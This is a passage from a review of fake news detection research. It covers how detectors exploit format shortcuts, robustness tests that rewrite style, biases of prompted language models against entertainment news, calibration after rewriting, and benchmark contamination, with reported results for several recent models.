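Wu and colleagues used rewriting differently in their detector, SheepDog. They paired each training article with two rewrites, one in a reliable-sounding style and one in an unreliable-sounding style. Training penalises the detector for wrong verdicts and for giving the three versions different verdicts. On the rewritten LUN articles, SheepDog reached an F1 of 85.6, compared with 52.5 for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. The gains were smaller on PolitiFact (from 76.2 to 81.0) and GossipCop (from 71.0 to 74.5). SheepDog also learns to predict a language model's reasons for calling an article fake, but nearly all of the gain on LUN came from the rewrites, since F1 was only 53.3 without them.

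A detector trained on a fixed set of rewriting prompts may learn to resist only those prompts. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate new prompts in each round of training. The model is given information on how much earlier prompts confused the detector and is used to generate prompts that confuse it more. The method then selects prompts that differ from one another and preserve the text's meaning.

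*MANTIS* chooses the hardest rewrite separately for each article. All six versions exist before training starts. At every step, the program selects the version on which the detector currently does worst and trains the detector on that version and the original.

| Detector | Correct verdicts overturned, PolitiFact | Correct verdicts overturned, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.1% | 15.7% |
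| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| MANTIS, originals only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| MANTIS, originals and a random rewrite | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| MANTIS, originals and the hardest rewrite | 7.5% | 5.1% |

Choosing the hardest rewrite clearly helps on GossipCop, but much of MANTIS's advantage over RoBERTa comes from starting with a far larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training that model on the original articles alone lowers the overturned share from 15.7% to 9.1%.

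The protection is also partly specific to the rewrites used in training. On Wu and colleagues' rewritten PolitiFact articles, which imitate named publishers, MANTIS's F1 fell from 93.5 to between 82.0 and 88.6. Despite its resistance to changes of style, MANTIS judged unfamiliar stories poorly. After training on English celebrity news, it was only 61% accurate on the original versions of Chinese posts and news from the platform Weibo.

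*FACTGUARD* uses a language model to extract the events from a story, so that writing style has less influence on the detector. This should remove slang and sensational wording, but it might not hide the difference between articles and posts. The true Millbrook article yields a vote count, a location, an end date, a reason and a source, while a post usually yields fewer facts. A detector could therefore learn to label short lists of facts as false.

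### Better detectors on the same benchmark

None of these methods fixes a benchmark in which the true items are articles and the false ones are posts. On the unchanged test set, the earlier detector that judges only content and is right 75% of the time would still rank below the one that follows format and scores 96%. A developer who removed the shortcut from a detector would see its score fall and might well conclude that the change was a mistake.

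The benchmark can't show that a remedy worked, either. If a new detector scores 94% on it, the score could come from judging claims or from format cues that the remedy missed. Distinguishing the two requires testing the detector on true posts and false articles.

The most successful remedies create these missing combinations for training. SheepDog and MANTIS both train the detector on true stories in a sensational style and false ones in a sober style. A team that writes and checks true posts and false articles for training should also put some in the test set, as a first step toward a matched benchmark.

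### Which test to run first

A sensible order starts with the cheapest test that changes only one thing:

1. Run a style swap on the finished detector, with changes of length and genre as well as tone, and with a plain paraphrase as the control.
2. Train new copies of the detector on a reversed split and on a balanced control set, keeping the share of false items the same throughout.
3. Test the detector on another dataset, preferably one with similar topics and labelling rules. Report ROC-AUC and the error rate for each class, so that a change in proportions doesn't look like a loss of ability.

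The results may seem to conflict, often because the tests answer different questions.

| Results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The style swap flips many verdicts, but so does the plain paraphrase | The detector is sensitive to any rewording, and reliance on style is unproven |
| The style swap flips few verdicts, but accuracy on the reversed split is far below 50% | The method can learn the shortcut, but this detector hasn't relied on it, perhaps because its training data offered an easier clue |
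| The detector passes the style swap and the reversed split but fails to transfer | Topic, publisher, labelling rules or class proportions differ, or the datasets differ in a format feature that neither test changed |
| The detector transfers well, but accuracy on the reversed split is far below 50% | The two datasets probably share the shortcut |

If a style swap and a transfer test give conflicting results about whether a detector uses format, the style swap deserves more weight, provided readers have checked the claims. It compares two versions of the same story, so a difference in topic or labelling can't explain the result.

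## Language models asked for a verdict without training

A prompted detector can't learn a shortcut from a benchmark's labels, but its original training may already have led it to expect that text with a certain feature, such as a tabloid tone, is false.

A model's expectations about how fake news is worded can raise or lower its benchmark score. Suppose a prompted model flags 20% of true items and 50% of false ones when the wording is sober, but 50% of true items and 80% of false ones when the wording is sensational.

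| Balanced benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True items sober, false items sensational | 80% |
| Both classes half sober, half sensational | 65% |
| True items sensational, false items sober | 50% |

A trained detector could score well on either mismatched benchmark, because it learns whichever pairing of format and label the builder chose. The prompted model scores well only if the pairing matches an association it already has. Researchers can therefore look for such an association by comparing the model's scores on the two pairings.

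*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have built-in priors about the credibility of news outlets. These priors correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses publishers.

### False alarms on entertainment news

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, May 2026) tested whether models distrust a whole genre. Lai compared 1,421 pieces of celebrity gossip with 379 pieces of hard news, such as reports on court cases and official investigations, all of them real articles from GossipCop. Four models read each article and answered "real" or "fake" without searching for evidence.

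| Model | Real entertainment news flagged | Real hard news flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

On a balanced benchmark, replacing the true hard news with true entertainment news while keeping the same fakes would lower GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 4.4 points. The choice of true items therefore affects the score of a model that never trained on them.

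Claude and Gemini showed no clear gap between the genres, but they hardly ever flagged real articles in either genre as fake. Lai measured the share of fakes caught only for DeepSeek, which caught 51% of 347 fake entertainment articles. So the low false alarm rates of Claude and Gemini could reflect good judgement or just a reluctance to answer "fake".

Lai then ran a style swap on 50 real entertainment articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them as hard news, and all four models judged both versions.

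| Model | Flagged before | Flagged after | No longer flagged | Newly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 (22%) | 16 (32%) | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 flagged more articles after they were rewritten in a sober style. If tabloid style had caused the false alarms, the rewrites should have reduced them. But the increase could easily be chance. Nine verdicts changed, seven of them for the worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

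The swap also changed much more than style. The average article shrank from 231 words to 139, and the rewrites kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. A story that no longer names the people involved may look less credible in any style. The rewrites were also machine-written, which could have made some models less likely to judge them credible.

When Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly flagged, 94 of the verdicts changed. At that rate, a rerun without any rewriting would have changed the verdicts on about two of the five articles it flagged in the style swap, so the three corrections are weak evidence that the rewriting had an effect.

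Lai concludes that style alone doesn't explain the distrust of entertainment news. The results support that cautious conclusion, but they don't show that style has no effect. A better test would keep the length and names fixed, include a plain paraphrase and run each version several times.

To look for other causes, Lai read the one-sentence reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 false alarms. Of these reasons, 29 described claims about private life as impossible to verify, 21 dismissed entertainment journalism as a genre, 6 did both, and 29 did neither. The reasons are suggestive, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict.

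When Lai told DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it accepted 77 of the 155 real articles it had flagged as fake under the neutral prompt in the same session. Some of those verdicts might have changed on another run anyway. DeepSeek still caught about as many fakes (54%, compared with 51% before), so it hadn't simply become more lenient. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 false alarms.

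### Confidence after a change of style

Lai made entertainment news more sober but didn't make hard news more sensational. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, November 2026) tested changes in both directions. It also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 80 of them are correct.

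The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, suppose a model gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 40 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so

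ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Singh and colleagues tested three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used Wu and colleagues' rewritten test sets, in which the fakes imitate CNN or the *New York Times* and the true articles imitate the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The table shows accuracy on the originals and on the most damaging of the four combinations:

| Model | LUN, original | LUN, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
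|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 40.7% | 62.3% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.3% | 40.3% | 58.5% | 35.7% |

Scores this far below 50% are strong evidence that the models already associated an article's format with whether it was true, since they had not been trained on these benchmarks' labels. If the rewrites had only made the articles confusing, accuracy should have fallen no lower than about 50%.

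Singh and colleagues don't give separate error rates for true and false articles, but their results suggest that much of the loss in accuracy came from true news that looked like tabloid news. On LUN, Llama was about 37% accurate when the true articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% accurate when they imitated *The Sun*. Whether the fakes imitated CNN or the *New York Times* made much less difference. If half the articles are true and the fakes are the same in both cases, the 22-point gap means that Llama's error rate on true articles was 44 percentage points higher in the *Enquirer* style than in the *Sun* style.

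Another experiment rewrote true and false articles in the same style, so style no longer predicted the label. Objective or neutral rewrites had little effect on accuracy, though they raised it slightly on GossipCop. Sensational or emotional rewrites lowered accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. A model that called every sensational article fake would show a similar drop, since it would be right half the time. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so machine rewriting alone can't explain why some styles lowered accuracy much more than others.

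The small effect of the sober rewrites is consistent with Lai's style swap. The large losses came from sensational rewrites, which Lai didn't test.

Confidence was a poor indicator of errors. On the original LUN articles, Llama had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.016. Averaged over the four rewritten sets, its ECE rose to about 0.335 and its accuracy fell from 87% to about 49%. Singh and colleagues describe the models as just as confident as before, which slightly overstates the result for Llama. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so Llama's average confidence was at most about 82% after rewriting, down from at least 85%. That drop is still small compared with the 38-point loss of accuracy. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

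Singh and colleagues also studied how the verdicts formed inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the intermediate result after each layer into a provisional answer. On original articles, an answer emerged about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The models then became overconfident, but the last layers brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. This correction largely failed on rewritten articles.

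One alternative explanation is that sensational machine-written text is so unusual that it would disrupt these models on any task. Singh and colleagues suggest testing this by asking the models to identify the topic of the same rewrites. If the models could still do that, the problem would be specific to judging truth.

### High scores on a test with no true articles

MANYFAKE, from April 2026, raises a different problem. Because it contains only fakes, always answering "fake" would beat every model that Wang and colleagues tested. The table gives the share caught for four of the six kinds of fake, after one or more rounds of revision:

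| Model | Story from a topic alone | Story built on a false claim | True facts with small changes | True claim in the wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 29.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 73.5% | 86.7% | 48.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 67.4% | 87.6% | 51.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 82.0% | 91.7% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 91.5% | 94.7% | 66.0% | 65.8% |

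Gemini 3 Flash caught nearly all the wholly fabricated stories but missed about a third of those that mixed truth and falsehood. Wang and colleagues conclude that obvious fabrication is close to solved within the benchmark and that progress is needed on mixed stories. They also report that reasoning helps. It clearly helped Gemini, but GPT-5.1 caught about 63% of fakes without reasoning and 62% with it, averaged over all six kinds.

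The gap in catch rates between the kinds of fake is informative even without true articles, because a model that always answered "fake" would show no gap. But catch rates alone don't measure a detector's accuracy, which also depends on how often it flags true articles. Gemini catches 66% of fakes with slightly altered facts. On a balanced test, its accuracy would be 82.5% if it flagged 1% of true articles, but 63% if it flagged 40%.

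In Lai's test, Gemini 3 Flash flagged only about 1% of real articles, which suggests that it isn't labeling everything fake. But Lai used other articles and a neutral prompt, while the MANYFAKE prompt instructs the model to act as a fact-checking analyst and use "misinformation patterns". A model might flag more real articles under that prompt.

The format of the fakes may also help explain GPT-4o's very low scores. The prompts specified a neutral, professional tone, so a model that treats this tone as a sign of truth would miss many of them. A general tendency to avoid answering "fake" could also contribute. Adding true articles in the same tone would show how often GPT-4o wrongly labels them fake, and rewriting the fakes as tabloid stories would test whether tone affects its verdicts.

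### Remembered answers

Prompted models can also score well because of contamination, which means that they have already seen the test items, or information that gives away the answers, during training. Contamination concerns what a model remembers about the claims, while a format shortcut concerns the form of the text. Different changes to a test affect them differently:

| Change to the test | If the model relies on format | If the model relies on memory |
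|---|---|---|
| Same claims in a new format | Verdicts may change | Verdicts should stay the same |
| New names in the same format | Verdicts should stay the same | Verdicts may change |
| New stories in the same formats | The problem remains | The problem should shrink |

*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 23%. Xu and Yan deliberately trained GPT-4o-mini on the test items and their labels, and its score on claims from recent social media posts rose from 0.62 to 0.85. This shows how much inflation is possible in an extreme case, but doesn't measure the inflation in existing benchmark scores. *SSA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that accuracy on LIAR2, an expanded version of LIAR, rose steadily with added contamination.

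Xu and Yan also tested 17 ordinary models on LIAR2 claims with invented names, such as "VaxGen" for Pfizer. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points for 15 of them, and the largest fall was about 10 points. This suggests most of the models didn't depend heavily on remembering particular names in those claims. However, replacing a name also prevents a model from using legitimate knowledge about the company, so a fall wouldn't prove that the model had been trained on the test.

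He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, looked for contamination that nobody had added deliberately. They collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025 and had six models write a fact-checking article about each from memory. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the evidence in the model's article closely matched that in a professional fact-check. Between 17% and 29% of claims published after a model's training data ended met this criterion, because older facts were often enough to settle a new claim.

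Systems built on these models scored up to 11.34 macro F1 points higher on potentially contaminated claims than on the others. Some of that gap may exist because claims that older facts can settle are easier in other ways. Whether the gap counts as inflation also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Using background knowledge is a fair way to judge a claim, but He and colleagues wanted to measure how well systems find new evidence.

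Memorization can also hide a model's expectations about the tone of true and fake news. If a model has memorized that a celebrity story was true, it may label the story true in any style and appear unaffected by tone. PolitiFact and GossipCop are old enough for this to be a concern, so a style swap on new stories would be a stronger test.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses new stories, drawn from 737 news events in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote all 4,392 claims about them, whether real, fake or ambiguous, and people checked the claims. The three classes were about equal in size, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

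GPT-5.2 was 48% accurate when given only evidence from at least three days before the event, and 77% accurate with evidence from up to three days after it. The claims were the same both times, so neither their format nor their writer can explain the 29-point gain. Wording could have raised the 48% somewhat, since the same writer may still phrase real, fake and ambiguous claims differently.

### Which models researchers have tested

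| Study | What it tested | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Lai | Genre and a sober rewrite | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| *MANTIS* | Style, emotion and framing | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Singh and colleagues | Style and calibration | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Wang and colleagues | Kinds of generated fake | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash |
| He and colleagues | Contamination | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 |
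| Xu and colleagues | New claims with changing evidence | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B |

None of these studies tests the newer GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. Results from older models are a poor guide to how these would perform, because GPT-5.1 improved so much on GPT-4o in MANYFAKE and the four models in Lai's study treated entertainment news so differently. The studies also don't give a current model the same new story as both an article and a post, with true and false versions of each, which would be the closest comparison to a benchmark that contains both formats.
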